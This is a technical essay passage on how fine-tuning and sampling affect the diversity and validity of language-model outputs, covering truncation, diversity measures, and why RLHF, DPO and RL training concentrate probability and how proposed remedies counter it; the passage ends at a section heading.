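### Why every string is possible

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so a token with a finite score always gets a probability above zero. Every finite text that the generation rules permit therefore has a probability above zero, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash*.

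Under a literal reading of the theorem, a base model and its fine-tuned version both have full breadth and no validity, because both can produce every string, valid or invalid. Fine-tuning changes how likely each string is but not which strings are possible, so it neither reduces breadth nor adds validity.

Training pushes a model to give every word at least a little probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) explains that the loss on a word in the training text is −log of the probability the model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The paper describes the model's next-word distribution as a mixture, λP\* + (1 − λ)Q, where P\* is the true distribution, Q is close to uniform and λ is close to 1. Even if 1 − λ is only 0.001, a text of 1,000 words has a 63% chance of containing at least one word drawn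 from Q.

### What a cut-off keeps

Developers commonly deal with this by truncating the distribution, which means setting the probability of unlikely tokens to zero and rescaling the rest. Top-k and top-p sampling both do this. A simpler rule keeps every token whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold ε. The support then excludes some outputs, and the impossibility proof covers models sampled this way.

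Hewitt and colleagues treat the tokens that survive the cut-off as an estimate of the support of P\*. They score this estimate with a weighted sum of two errors. The first is a loss of breadth, measured as the share of the true distribution that the cut-off removes. The second is a loss of validity, measured as the share of the truncated model's probability that still falls on invalid words. Both errors are defined for a single step. A whole text stays possible only if all its tokens survive, so one unusual word can remove an otherwise ordinary answer.

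Top-p sampling and a fixed probability threshold can keep different sets of words. After "My name", the older model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 then keeps only "is", so it can never produce "My name was". A fixed threshold of 0.0003 allows more continuations. After "The", top-p sampling keeps over ten thousand words, and a fixed threshold would have to be impractically small to keep as many.

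*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) shows that a high enough probability threshold can guarantee validity if there is a limit on how far the model underestimates any token. Suppose the model always gives a token at least 90% of its true probability. The valid tokens then share at least 90% of the model's probability, which leaves at most 10% for the invalid ones, so keeping only tokens with probability above 0.1 removes every invalid token. In general, if the model underestimates log-probabilities by at most δ, a threshold of 1 − e^(−δ) is enough.

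The same threshold can also remove every valid token. If ten valid tokens each have a true probability of 0.1, the model might assign 0.09 to each and the remaining 0.1 to one invalid token. Keeping only tokens above 0.1 removes them all, and a threshold low enough to keep the valid tokens also keeps the invalid one. This loss of breadth comes from using a single threshold, not from tell-tales or unidentifiable targets. Finlayson and colleagues proposed a rule that uses the structure of the model's final layer to keep some unlikely tokens while dropping more likely ones.

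### Ten valid answers

Suppose a prompt has exactly ten valid answers, each a single token. Model A gives each answer a probability of 0.1. Model B gives one answer 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. Both models give invalid answers no probability and every valid answer some, so both have validity and full breadth.

Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. Its exponential, e^H, is called an *effective number*. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a system with an effective number of h is as diverse as one with h equally common species. The expected number of different answers in n samples is Σ (1 − (1 − p)^n), where each term is the chance that a given answer appears at least once.

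| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 10 | 10 |
| Entropy in nats (bits) | 2.30 (3.32) | 0.50 (0.72) |
| Effective number of answers | 10 | 1.65 |
| Expected different answers in 16 samples | 8.15 | 2.34 |
| Expected different answers in 500 samples | 10.00 | 9.94 |
| Answers left by a threshold of 0.005 | 10 | 10 |
| Answers left by a threshold of 0.02 | 10 | 1 |
| Answers left by top-p sampling at 0.95 | 10 | 5 |
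| Answers left by temperature 0.6, then top-p at 0.95 | 10 | 1 |

With 16 samples, Model B gives its most likely answer every time in 22% of trials, and any particular rare answer has only a 15% chance of appearing. With 500 samples, the two models produce nearly the same number of different answers. A rare answer with a probability of one in ten thousand would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of appearing.

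The last row uses the sampling settings that Karouzos and colleagues applied to every model they compared. A temperature of 0.6 raises each probability to the power 1/0.6 before rescaling, which increases the probability of Model B's most likely answer from 0.91 to 0.995. Top-p sampling then removes the other nine answers. Model B does lose breadth under these settings, but it gains no validity, because all nine answers were valid. Its operator could restore them by changing the sampling settings, without retraining.

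Whether measured diversity and breadth agree thus depends on how evenly a model spreads probability over its support. In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) restate validity, for finite sets of strings, as the probability that an output is valid, and breadth as the probability that a valid string, picked uniformly, lies in the support. They call a generator *balanced* if it gives equal probability to every string in its support. If a balanced generator falls short of perfect validity by at most ε′ and of full breadth by at most ε, its distribution is within max(ε, ε′) of the uniform distribution on the valid strings in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs.

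Model B has perfect scores for both validity and breadth, yet its total variation distance from the uniform distribution is 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. The result does not apply because Model B is not balanced. For a balanced generator, the effective number would equal the number of possible answers, and the fourth premise would hold. Fine-tuned models are often far from balanced. For example, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97 even though other integers were also correct.

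The same gap exists for errors. Panigrahi and colleagues note that an algorithm can keep its error rate low even when many of its distinct outputs are wrong, by repeating correct strings more often than incorrect ones. If 990 of 1,000 outputs are copies of one correct answer and the other ten are all different and wrong, the error rate is 1%, but ten of the eleven distinct outputs are wrong.

### Missing strings and invalid strings

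The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions and gives different results in each direction. Let P be the true distribution, whose support is the target language K, and let G be the generator:

Forward: KL(P‖G) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/G(x))

Reverse: KL(G‖P) = Σ G(x) ln(G(x)/P(x))

The forward divergence averages over strings drawn from P. If the generator G gives zero probability to a valid string x, the ratio P(x)/G(x) is infinite, and so is the divergence. An invalid string adds nothing directly, because P(x) is zero. The reverse divergence averages over strings drawn from G, so it is infinite when G can produce a string that P excludes. A valid string that G never produces adds nothing to it.

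Kalavasis and colleagues use this contrast to connect their definitions to earlier work on image generators, which described mode collapse as an infinite forward divergence. They note that requiring a finite reverse divergence similarly leads to their definition of validity. With infinitely many strings, either divergence can be infinite even when the supports match, so an infinite value does not always mean that a string is missing or invalid.

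If P is the equal distribution of Model A and G is Model B, the forward divergence is 1.85 and the reverse is 1.80. Both are finite because P and G have the same support. If G always gives the same valid answer, the forward divergence becomes infinite and the reverse rises only to 2.30. If G instead gives each valid answer a probability of 0.099 and one invalid answer a probability of 0.01, the forward divergence is 0.01 and the reverse is infinite.

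A softmax model resembles the last case, since its reverse divergence is infinite whenever P excludes any string. Ordinary pretraining minimises an estimate of the forward divergence, so it penalises missing words heavily but only lightly penalises a little probability spread over bad ones. Preference training often adds a reverse divergence, but this divergence is measured from the starting model instead of from P, so a low value does not show that the outputs are valid.

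### What the diversity measures compare

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, divide diversity into variety (how many kinds are present), balance (how evenly items are spread among the kinds) and disparity (how different the kinds are). Breadth concerns only variety. Models A and B have the same variety and differ only in balance.

Some common measures compare only wording. *Distinct n-grams* is the number of different sequences of n words or tokens divided by the total number. Longer texts repeat more sequences by chance, so Karouzos and colleagues used a version that divides by the number of different sequences expected in random text of the same length. *Self-BLEU* is the average overlap in word sequences between each answer and the others, so a high score means low diversity. These measures treat "You could teach" and "Teacher is one option"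 as diverse even though they make the same suggestion, and treat "It is safe" and "It is not safe" as similar even though they contradict each other.

*Embedding distance* compares the meanings of answers. Another model turns each answer into a vector, and the score is the average distance between pairs of vectors, usually one minus the cosine of the angle between them. A set with fewer different answers can score higher. If sixteen samples contain eight copies each of two answers at distance 1, the average is 0.53. If they contain sixteen different answers, each at distance 0.5 from the others, the average is 0.50.

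The *Vendi score* handles that case better. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) start with a table K of similarities between n samples, in which each sample has similarity 1 to itself. They divide the table by n, take its eigenvalues λ_i, and calculate exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i). The result is an effective number that allows for similarity. It is 1 if all the samples are identical and n if they have nothing in common. The score is 2 for the two repeated answers and 7.1 for the sixteen different ones. For the seven data scientists and three pilots that Llama-3-8B-Instruct named, it is 1.84 if the two jobs count as completely different and 1.64 if their similarity is 0.5. The score still mixes all three components, so rare answers hardly affect it and absent ones don't affect it.

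Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based diversity measures on sets of 10,000 items, changing one component at a time and checking whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. None responded to just one component. On sentences from Wikipedia, the Vendi score's average rank correlation with the true order was 0.77, and the best measure, graph entropy, reached 0.88. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, did worse than both. Results also depend on the embedding, since one designed to capture style could not detect differences in topic. Because the sets were large and drawn from an encyclopedia, how the measures compare may differ for sixteen answers to one prompt.

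A measure of *contradiction* uses a classifier that estimates whether one statement implies or contradicts another. For each pair of answers, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication. They then average the results over all pairs and subtract that average from 1. A score near 0 means the answers imply one another, a score of 1 means they are logically unrelated, and a score above 1 means contradictions outweigh implications. Wrong answers can raise the score. For example, if eight answers give one date for a battle and eight give another, the contradictions between them raise the score even though at least eight of the answers are wrong.

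*Counts of functionally different answers* group answers that a user would regard as the same. What counts as different depends on the task, and *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) defines it for eight kinds of task. A request to name one Spanish-speaking country calls for different countries, a mathematics problem calls for different methods that reach the same result, and a request for a story calls for different plots or settings. A question with one correct answer calls for no variation.

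The researchers compared several measures with the majority verdict of eleven people on 105 pairs of answers. The rank correlation was 0.63 for vocabulary, 0.78 for embeddings, and 0.90 to 0.94 for language models that judged each pair by the definition for its task. Each kind of task had only 15 pairs, and the judging models were given the correct task category, so their advantage may be smaller in ordinary use.

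Such a count measures breadth only if it leaves out invalid answers, such as the Llama base model's anecdote about a film actress.

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, it equals 1 − (1 − s)^k. Models A and B both score 1 even at k = 1 because every answer they give is valid, so pass@k doesn't measure how many correct answers a model can give to one question. It can measure how many questions a model can answer. Wu and colleagues call the set of questions with at least one correct sampled answer the model's *empirical support*.

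Which problems a model appears able to solve depends on the number of attempts. After 16 failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is still 17%, and after 8,192 it falls to 0.037%. On one set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, Wu and colleagues found that a model trained by reinforcement learning solved 96% at the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts.

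For a single prompt, the closest measure of breadth is the number of functionally different valid answers in a large sample. The closest measure of how many problems a model can still solve is pass@k with a large k. Both give lower bounds, because the model may also be able to produce valid answers that were not sampled. A more direct test would take a list of known valid answers and compute the probability the model gives each one, summed over its different wordings. Wu and colleagues did part of this when they measured the probability of solutions written by other models before and after reinforcement learning.

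### Across prompts, models and viewpoints

The generator in the theorems receives no prompt, so its support is everything it can produce. A chatbot that always answers "teacher" to one wording of a question and "doctor" to another has no variety within either prompt but can still produce both answers. Another model might write sixteen different stories for each prompt but use the same sixteen plots every time, which comparing samples from one prompt would not reveal. Comparing one answer from each of many prompts would not show whether the model had lost alternatives within a prompt.

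Variety across models is separate from variety within one model. If one company's model always says "teacher" and another's always says "doctor", neither varies, but their users together see both answers. If both models give the same ten answers with equal probability, each varies, but the second adds nothing new. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all tended to compare time to a river when asked for a metaphor involving time. The models could produce other images that were absent from ordinary samples, and did so when explicitly asked for different kinds of answer. Jain and colleagues also report that these requests increased the area covered by the answers' embeddings by a factor of 1.6 to 3.5, but a measure of that kind, the area of the convex hull, came last in tests by Su and colleagues.

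A sample may also vary in wording without varying in viewpoint. Sixteen answers to a question about immigration could use different arguments and examples but all support the same policy, while four short answers could cover four positions. Karouzos and colleagues distinguish statistical spread from the range of perspectives that answers represent, and they measure only the first. A high contradiction score could mean that a model expresses several defensible positions or that it is merely inconsistent. To find out which viewpoints have become rare, researchers would have to list the positions people hold on a question and check the answers for each one.

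## Why preference training concentrates probability

Fine-tuning can make a valid answer very rare without making it impossible. The objective behind RLHF and DPO has an exact solution, which helps separate the narrowing that validity requires from the narrowing caused by other parts of training.

### The optimum of reward training

Let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y before reward training, r(y) its score, and π the model that training adjusts. RLHF maximises

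E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀).

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets its weight. To find the best π, define a new distribution

p_β(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into β ln Z − β KL(π‖p_β). The first part does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only if π equals p_β, so p_β is the unique optimum. DPO has the same optimum.

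Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

p_β(y₁) / p_β(y₂) = (π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)) · e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

Suppose every valid answer scores 1 and every invalid answer scores 0. The last factor is then 1 for any two valid answers, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the starting model. For example, suppose the starting model gives ten suitable jobs 3% each and puts the other 70% on anecdotes and exam questions. At β = 0.1, the optimum gives each job almost exactly 10% and everything else about 0.01% in total. Overall variety falls because the anecdotes and exam questions almost disappear, but the valid answers are as evenly spread as before.

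As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the starting model restricted to its valid outputs, which Dymetman (2026) calls the *filtered model* in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Of all fully valid distributions, it has the smallest divergence from the starting model. Enforcing validity alone therefore need not make a model favour some valid answers over others. Dymetman also gives a formula for the β that produces any chosen share of valid outputs. In the example above, 99% validity needs a β of about 0.18.

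Filtering does not add variety either. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if the starting model favours one correct answer over another by 15 to 1, the optimum does too, whatever the value of β. The target is then concentrated only because the starting model already was.

### Small differences in score

Suppose two valid answers are equally likely before training, and one scores 1.0 and the other 0.9. After training, the first is e^(0.1/β) times as likely as the second. The table gives each answer's share of their combined probability.

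| β | Both score 1.0 | Scores of 1.0 and 0.9 | Scores of 1.0 and 0.9, forward penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% and 50% | 73% and 27% | 71% and 29% |
| 0.05 | 50% and 50% | 88% and 12% | 81% and 19% |
| 0.01 | 50% and 50% | 99.995% and 0.005% | 95% and 5% |

The last column uses the forward divergence, KL(π₀‖π), instead of the usual penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that the optimum with this penalty is βπ₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ is greater than the highest score and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The forward divergence slows the narrowing but does not prevent it. With the usual penalty and β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the better answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

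Both answers are valid, so favouring one of them does not make the output more valid. Suppose there is also a third, invalid answer that scores 0 and starts out as likely as each of the others. At β = 0.05, it ends with a probability of about one in a billion if both valid answers score 1.0, and about two in a billion if they score 1.0 and 0.9. Scoring one valid answer lower therefore concentrates probability on the other and makes the invalid answer very slightly more likely.

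A developer may want this narrowing if the difference of 0.1 reflects real quality. To test whether it is necessary, GX-Chen and colleagues changed the scores of good answers so that the optimum gives them all the same probability. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a quality threshold and takes as its anchor z the above-threshold answer that is most probable under the starting model. Every other answer above the threshold then receives the score

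r(z) + β(ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(y)).

The added term cancels the starting model's preference for z. If that model is 15 times as likely to produce z as y, and β is 0.01, a bonus of only 0.027 for y is enough to cancel the preference.

One test of MARA trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on real user requests with a reward model. The starting model averaged 4.01 functionally different answers on a separate test set. RLOO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, lowered this to 3.88, while MARA raised it to 4.14 with the usual penalty and 4.62 with the forward one. A second reward model, not used in training, scored the answers 1.28 for RLOO, 1.45 for MARA and 1.60 for MARA with the forward penalty. By the answer count, diversity therefore rose without a loss of quality, although the gain from 3.88 to 4.14 is about the size of the standard error. However, the embedding measure of diversity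 fell from 0.220 in the starting model to between 0.186 and 0.193 after every kind of training, including MARA.

### How a majority preference becomes near-certainty

Many small differences in score come from disagreement among raters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of raters prefers one answer to another, the difference in their scores is ln(p/(1 − p)). If the two answers were equally likely before training, the ratio of their probabilities afterward is (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). At β = 0.1, a 55 to 45 split among raters becomes 88 to 12 in the model's answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* gives the example of an 80 to 20 split becoming 99.9999% to 0.0001%. The model matches the raters' split only when β is 1, but developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1.

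The same paper traces the problem to the KL penalty, which does two jobs at once. KL(π‖π₀) equals the cross-entropy H(π, π₀) minus the entropy H(π). The cross-entropy is low when the model writes text that was likely under the starting model, and the entropy is high when the model spreads its probability widely. A single β therefore controls both closeness to the starting model and spread. The paper's remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy a weight α of its own:

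E_π[r(y)] + α H(π) − β H(π, π₀).

The optimum is proportional to π₀(y)^(β/α) · e^(r(y)/α). With α = β this is ordinary RLHF. With α = 1, an 80 to 20 split among raters stays at 80 to 20 if the starting model gives both answers equal probability. But a large α also brings the starting model's probabilities closer together, which can lower quality. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, a probability ratio of a million to one between fluent and garbled text shrinks to about four to one, unless the reward also separates them.

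One experiment compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO at raised temperatures, using Mistral-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. It drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and scored them on three measures of quality and three of diversity. For all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, Soft Preference Learning gave more diversity at a given quality. For six of the pairings, it also beat DPO combined with each cut-off rule tested.

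That result shows that part of the quality loss at high temperatures is avoidable, but not that a chat model can regain its diversity without losing any quality. Soft Preference Learning is ordinary DPO when α = β, and quality eventually fell as the researchers raised α above β. Some of the disagreement the method preserves may also be error. The HH-RLHF raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and exaggerating the majority view can filter out mistakes much as a vote does.

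The gain was clearer on multiple-choice questions. When α was slightly larger than β, the model trained with Soft Preference Learning answered more questions correctly than the DPO model, and its confidence matched its accuracy better. In mathematics, plain DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school-level problems, with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% and needed only 84 attempts to match its result.

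### Why a higher temperature is an imperfect remedy

Raising the sampling temperature restores some alternatives without retraining, but it affects every token, including those where only one choice makes sense. For example, a story can use many names for its doctor, but once the model has written the first half of a name, few continuations are sensible.

Suppose at every step one suitable token has a probability of 99.9%, and 1,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 0.1% equally. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 increases the unsuitable tokens' share to 4.9%. In a 100-token answer, the chance of at least one unsuitable token rises from about 10% to more than 99%.

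Stories from the Mistral experiment show the same thing. At a temperature of 1, the DPO model kept naming its doctor Amelia. At 1.4 it produced other names, but one story broke down into fragments of computer code. Soft Preference Learning with α/β = 2 also varied the names and family relationships, while keeping the stories readable. The ratio α/β works like a temperature on whole answers, so it preserves their order of probability. Rescaling each token separately, as ordinary temperature does, can change that order.

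### Collapse among equally good answers

Differences in score cannot explain every case of concentration. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. The optimum keeps the starting model's ratio between the two answers, yet all except one of the ordinary runs ended with a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often and were just as accurate, so validity did not require losing an answer.

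Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how training proceeds. They treat each possible answer as one option in a softmax and follow the exact gradient of the average reward. If p_i is the probability of answer i and a_i is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average, then

d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

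When two correct answers have the same advantage, the more common one gains probability faster because the model samples it more often. Suppose a model starts with two correct answers at 30% and 20%, and a wrong one at 50%. Solving the equations gives the correct answers probabilities of about 82% and 17% when 99% of outputs are correct, and about 93% and 7% when 99.9% are correct. In this example, the outputs become narrower as they become more valid, although a fully valid model could have kept the original ratio of 3 to 2.

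Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they call the collapse inevitable whatever the regularisation, because their theorem doesn't include a KL penalty. Adding one changes the objective so that the optimum keeps the ratio of 3 to 2. But a small penalty can act too late, because the model seldom samples an answer that has become rare, which leaves training few chances to make it more common again.

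Dymetman built a model small enough to compute everything exactly. Its outputs are strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a string is valid if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible strings are valid, and together they have about 35% of the starting model's probability. The trained model generates each symbol based only on the one before it, so it has no record of the first symbol when it generates the last. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

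In this example, validity does reduce breadth. The model has to rely on the middle symbol to end the string correctly, so each of that symbol's three values can serve only one valid string, and a fully valid model of this kind covers at most three of the nine. This limit comes from the model's memory, not from uncertainty about which strings are valid. The further collapse from three strings to one was unnecessary even for this model. A model that keeps all three is equally valid and closer to the starting model, so it scores higher on the training objective at every β. The collapse to one string must therefore result from the path of training rather than the objective.

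Dymetman found further evidence for this by giving the model enough memory to represent the filtered model exactly. Training with a small β still caused the trained model to collapse, but it collapsed much less when it had first been trained with a moderate β.

### Correcting for how often an answer appears

To counter this concentration, Sinha and colleagues divide an answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the current group of samples, a method they call *inverse probability scaling*. A common answer then no longer gains extra weight from being common. Without a KL penalty, the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards, so two answers that score 1.0 and 0.9 end at about 53% and 47%.

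The experiment compared the method with GRPO on Gemma-3 4B, using puzzles that each have a known, finite set of correct answers. GRPO is a standard method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. Scores are the percentage of all correct answers that the trained model found.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
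| Causal graphs that fit the results of interventions | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions that fit observed results | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The standard method had therefore lost, or never found, many correct answers that the same model could learn to give. These scores measure the number of distinct correct answers, not the proportion of outputs that are correct, so they do not establish that quality was equal. The alternative method is also sensitive to its settings. On the causal task, it scored 17.6% with groups of four samples, hardly better than GRPO, and did best with groups of 16.

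The method is harder to apply to ordinary conversation for two reasons. First, it requires a way to tell when two outputs are the same answer. If every essay in a group is worded differently, each counts as a separate answer that appears once, and the scaling has no effect. Second, making probability proportional to reward is safe only if bad answers score close to zero. If ten good answers each score 1 and a thousand bad ones each score 0.1, the bad answers together get 91% of the probability.

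Sinha and colleagues also report large gains in designing drug-like molecules, but their baseline was weak. On one task, their baseline, an established method called REINVENT, found about one molecule with a reward above 0.80 in 5,000 evaluations. GX-Chen and colleagues used REINVENT on the same task and found 100 such molecules after about 1,430 evaluations.

### Training towards the filtered model

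A different remedy keeps the filtered model as the target but changes how training measures the distance to it. The reverse divergence from the filtered model is infinite for any softmax model, so training cannot use it directly. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a family of divergences with a setting from 0 (forward) to 1 (reverse).

In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained to write mathematical proofs in Lean on about 10,000 problems, then tested on 200 others with up to 256 attempts each. GRPO without a KL penalty made the model much more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but the starting model overtook it at 16 attempts. On one problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times. The new method, with its setting at 0.25, beat the starting model at every number of attempts from 1 to 256. Its proofs were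 more often valid and it solved more problems in total, although it could no longer solve three problems within the same number of attempts.

This is strong evidence that training can increase validity without reducing how many problems a model can solve. However, no trained model had both the best first attempts and the widest coverage. Settings close to 1 gave the best first attempts, and settings close to 0 gave the widest coverage. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that looser adherence to the checker, which carries little risk in theorem proving, could matter more when developers want a model to follow a policy.

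Some researchers blame the reverse divergence for the loss of diversity. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, likewise argue that the usual focus on the reverse divergence has led researchers to neglect a remedy, and Dymetman reports that their alternatives improved both first and repeated attempts. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree that the direction of the divergence is decisive, showing that minimising either one leads to the same target if the model is flexible enough and training runs to completion. The two views are compatible if real training falls short of that ideal, as it did in Dymetman's small model. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether the divergence matters because models are too limited to match the target or because training takes a different path.

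A forward divergence can also have the wrong target. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) tested forward and reverse divergences as penalties for drifting from the starting model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the reverse penalty gave better results in mathematics. It attributes this to the forward penalty keeping the outputs more varied than was useful. That penalty discourages the model from losing anything the starting model might write, including wrong answers, while a forward divergence from the filtered model does this only for valid answers.

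### Rewards for variety

GX-Chen and colleagues also describe several training methods that reward variety directly. Diverse DPO builds its preference pairs from varied answers, so that the model isn't repeatedly trained towards the same preferred answer. Another method uses a classifier to identify answers that differ in meaning and adjusts their rewards accordingly. Unlike MARA, both need a reliable way to tell whether two answers are different.

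The Lean experiment included two rewards of this general kind. One gave extra credit for correct proofs that the model was unlikely to write, which improved first attempts and left coverage at 256 attempts about the same. The other rewarded a group of attempts if at least one succeeded, and it improved coverage with little change in first attempts. Training towards the filtered model at 0.25 achieved wider coverage than either reward.

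### Narrow demonstrations and a taste for the typical

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward and no β, but it can also narrow a model. Its training loss is lowest when the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations. If all the demonstrations come from one teacher that says "data scientist" seven times in ten and "pilot" three times, a perfectly trained student will do the same. If they come equally from ten teachers that each give a different answer, the student will give all ten answers equally often. How much the model narrows therefore depends on whose answers the developers collected, which fits Karouzos and colleagues' finding that the narrowing at each stage varied with the training data.

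The loss function does not favour a narrow range of outputs. Kruszewski and colleagues note that supervised training on the starting model's own answers, after a checker has removed the wrong ones, can also approximate the filtered model. A direct test of whether having few teachers narrows the outputs would change only the number of teachers and keep the quality of the demonstrations fixed.

Raters may add a bias of their own if they like text that feels familiar. Suppose an answer's score is its quality q(y) plus γ ln π₀(y), where γ measures the liking for typical text. The optimum is then proportional to

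π₀(y)^(1 + γ/β) · e^(q(y)/β).

For two answers of equal quality, training raises the ratio of their starting probabilities to the power 1 + γ/β. If γ is 0.05, a ratio of 2 to 1 becomes 4 to 1 at β = 0.05 and 64 to 1 at β = 0.01. The more typical answer gains probability at the other's expense, even though raters see no difference in quality.

One remedy, *verbalized sampling*, is to prompt the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. The most typical reply to "Name a job" may be "data scientist", but the most typical reply to a request for five jobs is a list of five different ones, so a preference for typical text no longer reduces variety.

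Jain and colleagues tested two kinds of prompt, one asking for several answers at once and the other asking for a new answer while the earlier ones remain in view. Their version of these prompts first classifies the request, then states what should vary for that kind of task. They report more functional diversity on tasks where users want it, while questions with a single correct answer still got that answer. When they also measured quality by standards suited to each task, they found evidence that the usual trade-off between diversity and quality may come partly from using the same measures for every task.

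## How much diversity is lost, and whether what disappears was wrong

Fine-tuning can make wrong answers rarer, right answers rarer, or both. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF reduces the variety of a model's answers, both within one prompt and across prompts. The tasks where they saw this included summarising.

*Base models beat aligned models at randomness and creativity*, a 2025 paper by West and Potts, reports a similar finding. As with the random integers in the 2022 post, removing errors can't explain a loss of variety in random choices. For most other requests, it is harder to tell what was lost.

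### Repetition in current chat models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with a chatbot. They chose 100 of these and sampled 50 answers to each from every model, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. The main results cover 25 models. For each model and request, they averaged the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of answers. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

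For scale, Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this is too low a baseline, because any two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Using answers shared by Jiang's team, they found that even when two answers to the same request gave different ideas, their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering algorithm sorted the ideas.

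In one of Jiang's tests, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs of responses to the same request had a similarity above 0.8. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The repetition is therefore real, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same question.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map of the answers, Jiang and colleagues saw a large group that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in 3.3%. The answers contained 144 different comparisons, or 78 excluding one model that replied with long lists. One comparison dominates and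 many others remain at low rates, but these figures combine all the models, so they do not show that each model still produces every comparison.

Nobody knows whether 90% is too high, because neither team measured how often people would compare time to a river in reply to this request. People have made that comparison since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. They also tried 12 topics on 15 newer models, and responses about time were among the least varied.

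The researchers tested whether rewording the request would bring out other ideas. Two of the strongest rewordings told the model to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. Among answers that the labelling model could classify, these cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance.

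Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the conclusion that only changes to training can restore diversity. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* makes more cautious claims. It presents changes to training as one part of the remedy and describes the two groups as features of the map.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether reward models, whose scores are used in training, give equally good answers equal scores. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with reward model scores. The scores and ratings agreed less well among answers that people rated about the same. Training could therefore favour some good answers over others that people consider just as good, and the last section showed how a small difference in score can become a large difference in probability. However, part of the drop in agreement is statistical, because when answers are similar in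 quality, random variation accounts for more of the differences in their ratings, which lowers any correlation.

These results describe finished chat models. To find out what fine-tuning itself changed, researchers have to compare them with their base models.

### What Olmo 3 loses at each stage

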